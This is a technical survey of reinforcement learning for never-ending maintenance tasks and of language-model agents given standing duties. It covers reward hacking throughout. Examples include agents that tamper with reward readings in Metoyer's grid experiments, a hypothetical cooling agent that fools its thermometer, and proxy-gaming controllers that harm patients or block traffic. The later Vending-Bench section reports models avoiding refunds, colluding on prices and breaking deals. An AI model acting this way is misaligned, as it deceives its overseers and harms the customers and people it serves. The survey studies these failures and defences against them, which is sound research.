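Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, explain why the value-based method can also go wrong in large networks. In the first step of the trace, δ is 3 and V(A) moves by exactly αδ, or 1.5. In a neural network, states share weights, so an update may move the estimate by a different amount. The average is then based on an error that doesn't match the actual change, and the mismatch accumulates.

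In the Atari game Breakout, an algorithm that optimizes average reward could diverge in its estimate of that average, R̄. Updating R̄ with the measured change in the network's predictions, divided by the step size α, kept the estimate stable. This method also improved reward centring in Pong, where the usual method had been stable but slower to learn.

### Optimising average reward directly

With centring, the designer must still choose a discount factor. Several algorithms drop it and maximise average reward instead. Their target for each value estimate is R − R̄ + V(s′), the centred target with γ = 1.

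*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of SAC based on this principle and compares it with three earlier average-reward algorithms, ATRPO, APO and ARO-DDPG, on six simulated robots with 20 runs each. The new algorithm learned fastest and reached the highest scores. The earlier ones made no meaningful progress on some robots, including the humanoid.

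The average-reward algorithms did well on the swimmer task with no discount factor to tune. Ordinary SAC did poorly at the usual γ = 0.99. Careful tuning of γ solved the task, but small changes to γ undid the improvement.

Without a discount factor, the values that solve the average-reward equation are not unique. Adding the same constant to all of them gives another solution, so the estimates can drift together. Adamczyk and colleagues prevent this by always subtracting the value of one fixed state-action pair.

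Adamczyk and colleagues also had to decide how much to penalize a fall. Earlier work subtracted 100 points whatever the task. They instead set the penalty from the agent's recent average reward, so that it suits tasks with different reward scales. This is convenient for benchmarks, but it makes the penalty for a fall roughly equal to one step's reward. For a machine with a known repair bill, the designer should use that bill as the penalty. The researchers describe the best reset penalty as an open question.

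The researchers scored the average-reward algorithms on ordinary episodes, so these results don't show that such algorithms perform better without resets. Wan and colleagues tested only discounted algorithms. A designer choosing between a centred algorithm and an average-reward one therefore has little direct evidence and would do best to try both.

### Training a second policy to undo the task

Roboticists often want to train a robot on an achievement task without somebody resetting the scene after each attempt. In *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, one agent learns to move an object into a target bin and a second learns to reset the scene by putting it back. Each agent has its own reward and networks.

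*Leave no Trace* (2017) adds a safety check to this scheme. The second policy earns reward for returning to states like those at the start, such as standing upright. Its value estimates also indicate whether it could still recover from the robot's current position. If recovery looks doubtful, the program stops the first policy early and hands control to the second.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a version in which the second policy returns the agent to states from an expert's demonstrations, so the first policy practises from both easy and hard starting points. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) builds on the same method and tests it on four real manipulation tasks.

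People still have to help sometimes. In one real-world task in *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022), the robot switched between doing and undoing the task every 20 steps, and a person reset the scene every 400 steps. The method could in theory run without these resets, but the researchers found them necessary for getting the robot out of certain states.

In a maintenance task such as cooling a room, a policy that undoes the work would overheat the room so that the other policy could practise cooling it. This might be acceptable in an empty test room, but not in one full of working servers. The two rewards would also have to stay separate, because a single agent that earned both would be rewarded for heating and cooling the room in turn, like the agent that breaks a machine to repair it.

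A recovery policy is a better fit. *ReBound* (2026) trains a driving agent and gives control to a fixed, hand-designed controller after each collision. The agent regains control only after the car has gone a set number of steps without another collision. In a server room, an ordinary thermostat could take over when the temperature leaves a safe range. As with resets, the designer would need to penalize each takeover.

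This arrangement keeps the room safe but adds little variety to the agent's experience beyond what weather and changing server loads provide. The designer could add more by changing the target temperature within the safe range, much as Wan and colleagues gave their reaching robot a new target every 50 steps.

### Losing the ability to learn

An agent that runs for years also has to keep adapting. Neural networks can gradually lose this ability as training goes on, a problem called plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) notes that its precise cause is still unknown. Most remedies either constrain the network's weights or periodically return some of them to fresh starting values. (Researchers call the second kind "resets" too, but they reset the network and leave the environment alone.)

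McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained a simulated four-legged robot for 400 million steps and changed the friction of the ground every 20 million. Standard PPO training scored high at first and then collapsed, ending with an average score below zero. Methods that fully reset little-used units of the network also suffered collapses. The researchers' method moves such units only part of the way back to their starting values, and none of its 15 runs collapsed.

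How often the other methods collapsed depends on how large a drop counts as a collapse. The researchers counted one when the score fell by at least 8,000 points and stayed down for 4 million steps. With a threshold of 10,000 points, two of the other methods had no collapses either. With a threshold of 4,000, the new method still had none, while standard training and every full-reset method collapsed in more than 40% of runs.

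The experiment is also shorter than it sounds. The robot trained in 2,048 parallel copies, so if the 400 million steps are the total across all copies, each copy ran for about 195,000 steps, or about four and a half months at one step per minute.

Tests with sudden changes may overstate how much plasticity networks would lose in many real tasks. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds, in theory and experiments, that networks can keep their plasticity when the environment changes gradually. A server room has both kinds of change, since the seasons shift slowly but a new rack of servers can arrive overnight.

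The first weeks of training may need the most attention. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that plasticity loss is greatest very early in training and that noisy observations make it worse. When the researchers reset the network periodically, it lost less plasticity after each reset than after the previous one. This suggests resetting the network often at first and less often later.

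A cruder solution is to replace the network on a schedule. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that predicts electricity prices and trains a new network from scratch every month on the last twelve months of data. They offer it as a baseline to improve on, because it wastes earlier computation and can't learn anything that takes more than a year of data. With a cooling controller, though, operators can test each new network on recorded data before it takes over, while the old one keeps the room cool.

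## When the agent can satisfy the measurement instead of the task

An agent's reward depends on a measurement, which is sometimes easier for the agent to control than the condition being measured. If a vent sits next to the thermometer in a server room, the agent can get a good reading by blowing cold air at the thermometer while the servers overheat. A false reading of success earns reward only once in an achievement task, but in a maintenance task the reward depends on the reading at every step, so an agent that finds one way to hold the reading in place earns reward for as long as it runs.

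Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step the thermometer is in the target band. Cooling the whole room keeps it there 95% of the time and uses energy worth 0.20 points per step, which leaves 0.75. Blowing air at the thermometer keeps it there all the time and uses 0.01, which leaves 0.99. The difference of 0.24 per step adds up to a discounted total of 24 points at γ = 0.99 and 240 at γ = 0.999. An agent that never stops also has more time to discover the second strategy by accident.

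This is tampering, because the reading is false. Farming leaves the readings accurate, since an agent that breaks a machine to repair it really does make every repair in the log. Rewarding the machine's condition removes the incentive to farm, but it doesn't discourage tampering, because a false reading of the condition brings the same reward as a true one.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

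Metoyer tested both kinds of exploit in two small grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. A solution earns up to 1 point, and slower solutions earn less.

The agents also received a maintenance-style reward based on three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to a limit of 1. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking something up removes the need to grasp, and a change in a door removes the need to open. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 0.75. The reward at each step is the decrease in drive.

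Some agents had an extra action that set all three needs to zero. This action changes only the numbers that the reward function reads, not the grid itself, so using it is tampering. Metoyer used the PPO algorithm to train 80 agents with this action and 80 without it on DoorKey. Half of them trained with advantage normalization, a common step that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

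| Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, 2 of the 80 agents with the reset action solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of the 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, none of the 20 agents with the reset action succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

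The agents reset the needs instead of solving the puzzle, even though this earned them less reward. The total reward for falls in drive can't exceed the starting drive, however often the agent resets, so a run that leaves the puzzle unsolved earns at most 0.75. Metoyer worked out solutions for 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that the best policy, which the agents failed to learn, was to reset once or twice and also solve the puzzle. This earned at least 1.46.

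Instead, they learned nearly random behaviour. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14% to 17% of runs. Their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93% to 96% of the 0.75 available.

Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that random behaviour already earned too much of the reward from the needs. An agent choosing at random among seven actions presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step run, which is enough to collect most of the capped reward. After that, the reward from the needs mainly teaches the agent when to press, and the reward for reaching the goal comes too rarely to outweigh it. The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically early on, but very few learned the route.

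The same signal had helped before the agents could control it. With normalization on and the slower growth rate, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey from the task reward alone. Adding the needs raised this to 20, and adding the reset action lowered it to 1.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press:

| Cost per press | Agents that solved DoorKey | Share of steps spent pressing | Median run length |
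|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

In a simplified version of the puzzle, a perfect agent stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds 0.0114. The reset was therefore worth almost nothing to a perfect agent, yet it ruined training for nearly all the real ones. A designer can't dismiss a way of tampering just because the agent would gain little from it. The penalty needed to fix the problem was also small, somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, though Metoyer did not test the values in between.

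In a task without end, the penalty for tampering may have to be much larger. For the agent that blows air at the thermometer, a penalty applied at every step of tampering has to exceed 0.24 points, and a one-time penalty for redirecting the vent has to exceed 24 points at γ = 0.99. The designer also has to detect tampering before penalizing it, which was easy in Metoyer's experiment because the only way to tamper was a known button.

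### Farming, and predictions that failed

Agents without the reset action could still farm by dropping the key and picking it up again. In DoorKey with normalization on, farming became more common as the needs grew faster. Out of 20 agents, none farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

Farming wasn't worthwhile either. It kept the need to grasp low but left the other two needs near their maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, the farmers lost between 1.27 and 1.54 points per run on the needs, and none did as well as the best solution on any of the 200 layouts.

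Whether agents farmed depended on the training method as much as on the reward. At a growth rate of 1/40, none of 60 agents farmed when normalization was off. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training, but all of them went on to solve the puzzle, and none was still farming at the end.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments, and 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. One was a formula for the temptation to farm, based on the growth rate, the discount factor and the weight of the reward. It predicted that lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 would leave at most 2 farmers out of 10, but 7 farmed, as before. Another was that agents farm because they get into the habit before they find the goal. If so, starting them near the goal should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 without that change. Metoyer also expected only 3 of 20 agents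 to solve the puzzle with a penalty of 0.1 per press, and all 20 did. It seems hard to predict from a reward formula which exploits an agent will learn, so designers need to train agents and check how they behave.

These tasks were episodic. Every run started with the needs at 0.5, and the training code treated the time limit as a true termination. More importantly, the needs were added to an achievement task, and solving the puzzle remained the best policy because that task had its own reward. In a maintenance task, the agent's only goal is to keep the drive low. An agent that can reset the reading at every step holds the drive near zero, and an agent that doesn't tamper can't match this if disturbances keep arriving. Tampering is then the best policy under the reward, so improving the learning algorithm would only help the agent find it sooner.

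### Accurate readings of the wrong thing

An agent can also exploit a measurement that is perfectly accurate. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study controllers that maximise a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the designer's real aim. Three of their tests are simulations of ongoing control:

- An insulin controller earns reward for keeping the cost of treatment down, while the true reward measures the patient's health.
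- A few self-driving cars among human drivers earn reward for the average speed of traffic, while the true reward is based on everyone's total commute time. The cars learn to block the on-ramp. Traffic on the highway then moves freely, and the drivers on the ramp never get anywhere.
- A controller sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and its reward leaves out the political cost. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe the outcome as strict lockdowns even when infections are low.

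A fourth test is closer to tampering. A robot in a gridworld has to water tomatoes, but it can stand in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes appear watered.

Most of these proxies looked sensible when somebody chose them. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speeds do go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues build this kind of correlation into their definition of reward hacking. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that some existing policy, the base policy, reaches. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation is falsely reassuring because it covers only the situations the base policy reaches. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so their data don't reveal that failure.

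### Comparing where the agent ends up

A natural safeguard is to penalize the agent for departing from the base policy. The penalty usually measures how differently the two policies would act in each state the agent reaches.

In ongoing control, small differences in action can build up. Suppose an insulin controller gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every five-minute step, and each reduced dose leaves glucose 0.5 mg/dL higher than it would have been. No single step looks unusual, but if the drift isn't corrected, a patient who started at 120 mg/dL reaches 264 mg/dL a day later. Comparing the states the two policies visit would reveal this, because the base policy rarely lets glucose get that high.

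Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that it spends in state s taking action a. They subtract a penalty from the proxy reward:

penalty = λ√χ²

χ² = the average of μ_new/μ_base − 1 over the situations the new policy visits

Suppose the base policy leaves glucose above 250 mg/dL for 1% of the time, and consider only whether glucose is above that level. A new policy that doubles this to 2% has a √χ² of 0.10, while one that raises it to 50% has a √χ² of 4.9. The more common measure, KL divergence, uses the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old frequencies, so a situation that becomes 1,000 times as common counts as about 7 instead of 1,000.

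The penalty comes with a guarantee. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)/r

where each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward. With r = 0.8 and √χ² = 0.5, a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. The guarantee covers a fairly narrow range, though. At that distance from the base policy the proxy gain can't exceed 0.5, and below 0.3 the formula promises nothing. It also requires that the new policy never enter a situation that the base policy never enters.

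In practice nobody can list all the states of a glucose simulator, so the researchers train a classifier to tell the two policies' experience apart and calculate the ratio from its output. They measured the true reward of the finished controllers, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
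| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, comparing actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, comparing visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

(Both comparisons use χ², and each entry is the median of five training runs.)

For glucose, where drift matters most, comparing actions did slightly worse than leaving the base policy alone. Comparing visited states closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In traffic, comparing actions worked nearly as well as comparing states. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty prevented the disaster but closed only about 11% of the gap, because staying near the base policy gives the agent no information about political costs.

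The results also slightly overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers report the weight λ that scores best on the true reward for each method. A designer would have to choose λ without measuring the true reward, since one who could measure it would train on it directly.

Sometimes no weight λ on the distance penalty works. Suppose the base policy earns a proxy reward of 10, a good policy earns 12 at a distance of 2 from it, and a hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 5. The good policy beats the base policy only if λ is below 1, and it beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 6. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) checked for this problem in several gridworlds, with ten training runs in each, and found many cases without a suitable weight.

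A comparison of visited states is also only as reliable as the sensors that record them. If the agent blows air at the only thermometer, the log shows a room at 20 degrees, exactly as it did under the old thermostat. The comparison would reveal the tampering only if the state also included evidence of it, such as the position of the vent or the temperature inside the servers.

### Planning for the worst true reward

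Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but maximise the agent's worst-case return over all true rewards that have a correlation of r with the proxy. The solution is again a penalty on distance from the base policy, in a slightly different form.

By its own standard, the method works very well. In the traffic simulation, its worst-case score was −268, against about −19,600 for the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. But the worst case here is the choice of an imaginary adversary, and the score leaves out situations the base policy never visited. The differences in true reward are much smaller:

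| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |
| Method of Laidlaw and colleagues | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 |
| Same, with a better-trained classifier | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 |

(These come from new training runs, so they do not match the earlier table.)

In the pandemic simulation, the older method did worse than the base policy, so it was still hacking by the researchers' definition. Worst-case training fixed this, but so did training the classifier for longer, and the longer training accounts for nearly all of the improvement in both the pandemic and glucose simulations. It also raised the time needed to train a glucose controller from about 7 hours to 37. In the traffic simulation, worst-case training earned less true reward than the original method.

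The designer also has to guess r. In traffic, the best value was 0.3. With r = 0.1, the true reward fell to −1,428, well below the base policy's, because the agent was preparing for absurd rewards.

A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This variant earned the highest true reward in the pandemic simulation, −9.90. It also identifies the weights under which the controller would perform worst, so a designer can see which features to check. In traffic, the controller was most vulnerable to the weight on the distance between cars.

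### Asking people what the reward left out

People can point out what the designer forgot, which a penalty for unusual behaviour can't do. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill keep the designer's proxy reward and learn a correction to it. In each round they train an agent on the current reward, then show people pairs of runs, one from the agent and one from a reference policy, and ask which is better. The correction stays near zero where the proxy agrees with the answers. Where it disagrees, the method tends to lower the worse run's reward rather than raise the better run's, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high somewhere.

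They compared this with four other methods that learn from preferences, training each nine times. In the glucose, pandemic and tomato tests, it beat each of them by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. In the traffic test, the differences were not significant. The reference policy could even be randomly initialised, but the proxy had to contain some information, and a random proxy did not recover.

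The answers came from the true reward with added noise, not from people. Real doctors would have to compare glucose runs of 5,760 steps, or 20 days at five minutes per step. When the researchers trained new glucose controllers on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair, the patients' results eventually got worse. They recommend training for only as long as they had during the repair. An agent that learns for as long as it runs has no such stopping point, so somebody would have to keep comparing its behaviour and repairing its reward.

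*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that asks for preferences before any training. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a short list of things to measure. For a pandemic, these might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity. The method then makes up totals of these measures for whole runs and asks which are preferable, for example fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown or more cases under milder rules. The answers determine how much weight each measure gets in the reward.

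The resulting rewards ranked actual simulator runs in an order closer to the true reward's than rewards written directly by a language model did. Giving the model a very detailed description of the objective often didn't improve the reward it wrote. Asking about trade-offs in advance takes little effort and puts no patient at risk, but the weights can only cover consequences on the list.

### Are bounded rewards safer?

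Metoyer cites Pihlakas and Pyykkö for the proposal that bounded, homeostatic objectives are safer because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions. The basic argument is sound. An agent that gets more reward for every degree of cooling has a reason to freeze the building, but one that gets a fixed reward for staying between 19 and 21 degrees does not.

Metoyer's results also give some support for capping the total. With normalization off, no agent farmed the capped reward, while all 20 agents given a fixed, uncapped bonus for each event farmed it, with about 297 pick-ups per run.

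An agent with a bounded reward can still have reason to take extreme measures for a small gain. For example, the cooling agent ruins a neighbouring storeroom to raise its time in the band by one percentage point.

Bounding a reward doesn't help when it measures the wrong thing. Rewards for high average speed and low treatment cost both have ceilings. Treatment cost can't fall below zero, but the insulin controller still hurt its patients by trying to get closer to that limit.

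Limits on reward don't remove the incentive to tamper. The thermometer reward never exceeds 1 point per step, and the false reading still earned more than honest cooling. But if the total reward is capped, a smaller penalty can deter tampering. Suppose honest cooling leaves an average drive of 0.05, tampering brings the reading to zero, and an overheated room has a drive of 1. If the agent earns points equal to the fall in drive, tampering gains it about 0.05 points in total, so a single 1-point penalty is more than enough. If it instead loses points equal to the drive at every step, tampering gains it 5 points at a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and the same penalty is too small.

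The cap also reduces the reward for doing the actual task, as it did for repairs to the breaking machine. Keeping the room cool earns only 0.95 points more than letting it overheat, while the energy penalty of 0.20 points per step totals 20 points, so the agent scores highest by switching the cooling off.

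## Giving language-model agents standing duties

The cooling agent at the end of the previous section switches the cooling off because that earns it more reward. A language model, a program that generates text, usually gets a duty through written instructions and earns no reward for carrying it out. Its operator writes "keep the server room between 19 and 21 degrees" in a prompt, gives it tools for reading the thermometer and setting the valve, and runs it in a loop. At each step the model reads its context (the prompt and a record of what has happened so far) and writes its next action.

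### What changes when the duty is in a prompt

Before deployment, developers train these models by reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that end, such as fixing a bug or answering a question. The reward comes at completion, for example when the corrected program passes its tests. Evaluations also tend to use tasks that end. Shi, Li and colleagues observe in *AutoVend* (2026) that long tests of language-model agents commonly add more work on the way to a defined goal, whereas in an ongoing operation costs build up whether or not the agent acts. A model with a standing duty therefore has to rely on habits it learned from tasks that end.

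Some lessons from reward design apply to the prompt. The operator still has to choose a measure of success and define the condition to maintain. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" may lead to constant small corrections, and "keep it below 21" allows the agent to freeze the building. The operator also has to protect the measurement, since an agent told to keep an alarm quiet can switch the alarm off. An ordinary thermostat is a useful fallback because nobody can reset the building.

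For a language-model agent, the wording of the instruction determines whether the duty is to maintain a condition or respond to a change. "Restart the service whenever it crashes" describes an event, while "keep the service available" describes a condition. An agent given the first instruction has no reason to cause extra restarts, because it gets no reward for them, but it could follow the instruction exactly and still ignore a fault that crashes the service every hour. If the operator then chooses between agents by counting their restarts, the count acts as a reward and restores the incentive to cause extra ones.

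The calculations about discounting, average reward and termination assume an agent that maximises a known return, so they apply to a prompted language model only by analogy. Such a model has no discount factor γ from which anyone could work out whether it will start a ten-step overhaul, or how much it would give up to avoid being switched off. The calculations do apply if a developer trains the model on the duty itself.

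### Holding a quantity steady

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple long-running tasks. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps per task. At every step it read the current numbers and the rewards for its last action, and replied with one or two whole numbers. The rewards appeared only as text in the context and did not train the model.

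In the simplest test, the model keeps one value near a target by choosing how much to eat, while random changes push the value up and down. Deviations within a band carry no penalty. The second test has two such values, each with its own food. In the third, the model harvests potatoes from a stock that regrows more slowly the less of it remains. In the fourth, which isn't a maintenance task, the model divides up to 10 units per step between two resources. Each extra unit of a resource adds less reward than the one before, so an even split gives the highest reward.

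The project's code page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, gives a verdict for each test:

| Test | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| One value | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Two values | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Regrowing stock | Partly failed | Partly failed |
| Two resources | Failed | Mostly succeeded, but only with a hint to balance them |

Many failures came after a good start. In one two-value run, GPT-4o mini kept both values near their target of 100 for 41 steps. It then began feeding the second value at every step, whether or not it was low, and that value ended the run 227 above the target. In another run, the model raised the amount it fed by 5 units at nearly every step, up to 325, and finished with a value 10,978 above the target. The model could only add food, so the value could come down only through random falls. At 7 per step,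 the largest fall in the published extracts, removing an excess of 10,978 would have taken more than 1,500 steps.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often this happened, because they wanted to describe kinds of failure and not to rank models. But their annotated logs include only runs with a failure, and one extract comes from the ninth sheet of GPT-4o mini's log for the two-value test. If each sheet holds one run, at least 9 of the 10 runs failed in some way. By the same reasoning, Claude failed at least 6 of its 10 runs on the two-resource test without the hint. The logs also include milder faults than runaway maximising, such as a Claude run on the two-value test that kept to meals of 0 or 7 units, so runaway maximising may have occurred in fewer runs than these counts.

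With the regrowing stock, Claude took too much and slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini took too little, settling into harvests of 2, 3 and 4 in rotation even when the stock returned to its maximum of 20 after every harvest and the model could presumably have taken more.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. One is that the model continues the pattern of its own recent answers instead of responding to the current numbers. The tests did not require the message history, so an operator could check this fairly easily by showing the model only its instructions and the latest reading at each step, which would leave it no pattern to copy. Running out of context space is an unlikely cause, since the context was far from full.

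Another explanation is that developers train models on a plain sum of several rewards, so maximising one and neglecting the rest can score as well as balancing them. In one run with two resources, Claude gave all 10 units to the first from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. If the reward for each extra unit were inversely proportional to the total of that resource, another unit of the second would have earned about seven times as much reward at the end as another unit of the first. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models on rewards that diminish in this way.

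The prompts may be part of the cause, because each included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards". But the one-value test included the same instruction and mostly went well, so the instruction can't be the whole cause.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. In one game from *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), the agent has to work out how species in a small ecosystem eat, compete and produce waste, and plan its stocking accordingly. Over five attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 57.8 on a normalised scale, and the best human player 59.7. That is good evidence of skill, but the agent started afresh on each attempt, so it had less time to drift than one that runs continuously.

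### Keeping a fishery alive

An older fishery simulation, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), tests whether several models can preserve a resource they all want to use. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently. Each model can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, for a total of 120 tons over the 12-month simulation, but if each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they catch nothing more.

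Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and two scenarios with the same arithmetic. GPT-4o did best, and its groups lasted the full 12 months in 53% of runs. For most of the other models, no group lasted that long.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery test, both in its basic form and with a warning that Piatti and colleagues had also tried. The warning told the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Curvo and colleagues then added a version of their own, in which the agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before it made the house unlivable. The table shows how many months the groups lasted on average, out of 12:

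| Model | Fishery | Fishery with warning | Rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |

The warning gives the agents the sustainable catch, so they don't have to calculate it. It rescued GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70B, which suggests that these models lacked foresight more than they lacked the right aim. Piatti and colleagues likewise attribute most collapses to models' inability to predict the long-term effects of their actions.

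The rubbish version is harder to explain, because Curvo and colleagues designed it to be mathematically equivalent to the fishery. They suggest that the models treat losses differently from gains, and that they learned to take turns from text about household chores. Each result comes from only a few runs, but anyone who writes a standing duty into a prompt would still benefit from testing several wordings.

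Survival is also an incomplete measure of success. GPT-4o kept the fish alive for all 12 months, but each agent caught only 71 of the possible 120 tons. With the warning, each agent's catch rose to 116 tons. An agent that protected its cooling equipment by hardly ever running it would also get a misleadingly high score.

### Months of unattended business

In longer tests, a model runs a business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run one simulated vending machine. The shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and searched for a support team that did not exist. It then sent a notice that it was closing the business, although the task had no end and the simulation had no way to close the business. It later complained by email about fees charged after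 the supposed closure.

Here the model first misread the delivery schedule, which was a failure of skill, and then failed to recover. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when such breakdowns happened and when the context filled up, so lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

The successor test lasts a simulated year, with five runs per model, and adds complications such as adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Later models could handle the length. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was the first to pass reliably and earned far more than its rivals, but that it avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and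 Kimi K3, competed for a simulated year. They too began coordinating prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

These failures come from the objective. Not paying a customer's refund leaves the balance higher, so the balance is accurate but measures the wrong thing. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company behind the test, argues that models misbehave if their training environments rewarded it, and that they find ways to justify it to themselves. If so, rewards from tasks that ended are shaping what the model does in one that continues. Andon Labs saw behaviour improve in Claude Opus 4.8 and get worse in Claude Fable 5.

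Shi and colleagues test operating skill more thoroughly. Their agent runs 20 vending machines from one warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Deliveries take about three days, stock expires, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The score is the final cash plus the cost of all unexpired stock. They compare five models, with three runs each, against a simple program that sets stock targets from recent sales and restocks weekly.

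| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 0.60% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 65% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 0.60% |

Every run made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. It used about $240 of computing per run, by a rough calculation from its reported efficiency, while DeepSeek used about $3.

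The table also shows that the agents' ranking depends on how the duty is defined. Sonnet wasted the least stock, partly because it kept so little on the shelves. Its machines stood empty on 25% of machine-days, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek's. A duty to avoid waste would favour Sonnet, while a duty to keep the machines stocked would put DeepSeek well ahead of the rule-based program, even though the program earned far more than DeepSeek.

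Shi and colleagues also trace individual mistakes, while warning that these cases don't show how common each kind is:

- DeepSeek paid 35 yuan to revisit a machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since the day before, and added four items.
- Kimi K3 ordered an identical bundle of 21 products six times, although the warehouse already held 2,158 units of one of them. This looks a little like the repeated answers in *BioBlue*.
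- GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units to each of four machines when only three units were left in total. It corrected the mistake, then made it again five days later.

The first two are mainly failures of skill. The third is a failure to use memory, because the agent had a notebook that remained intact when the software condensed its older context. More experience did not clearly help. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, though changes in the simulated environment may explain some of the slowdown.

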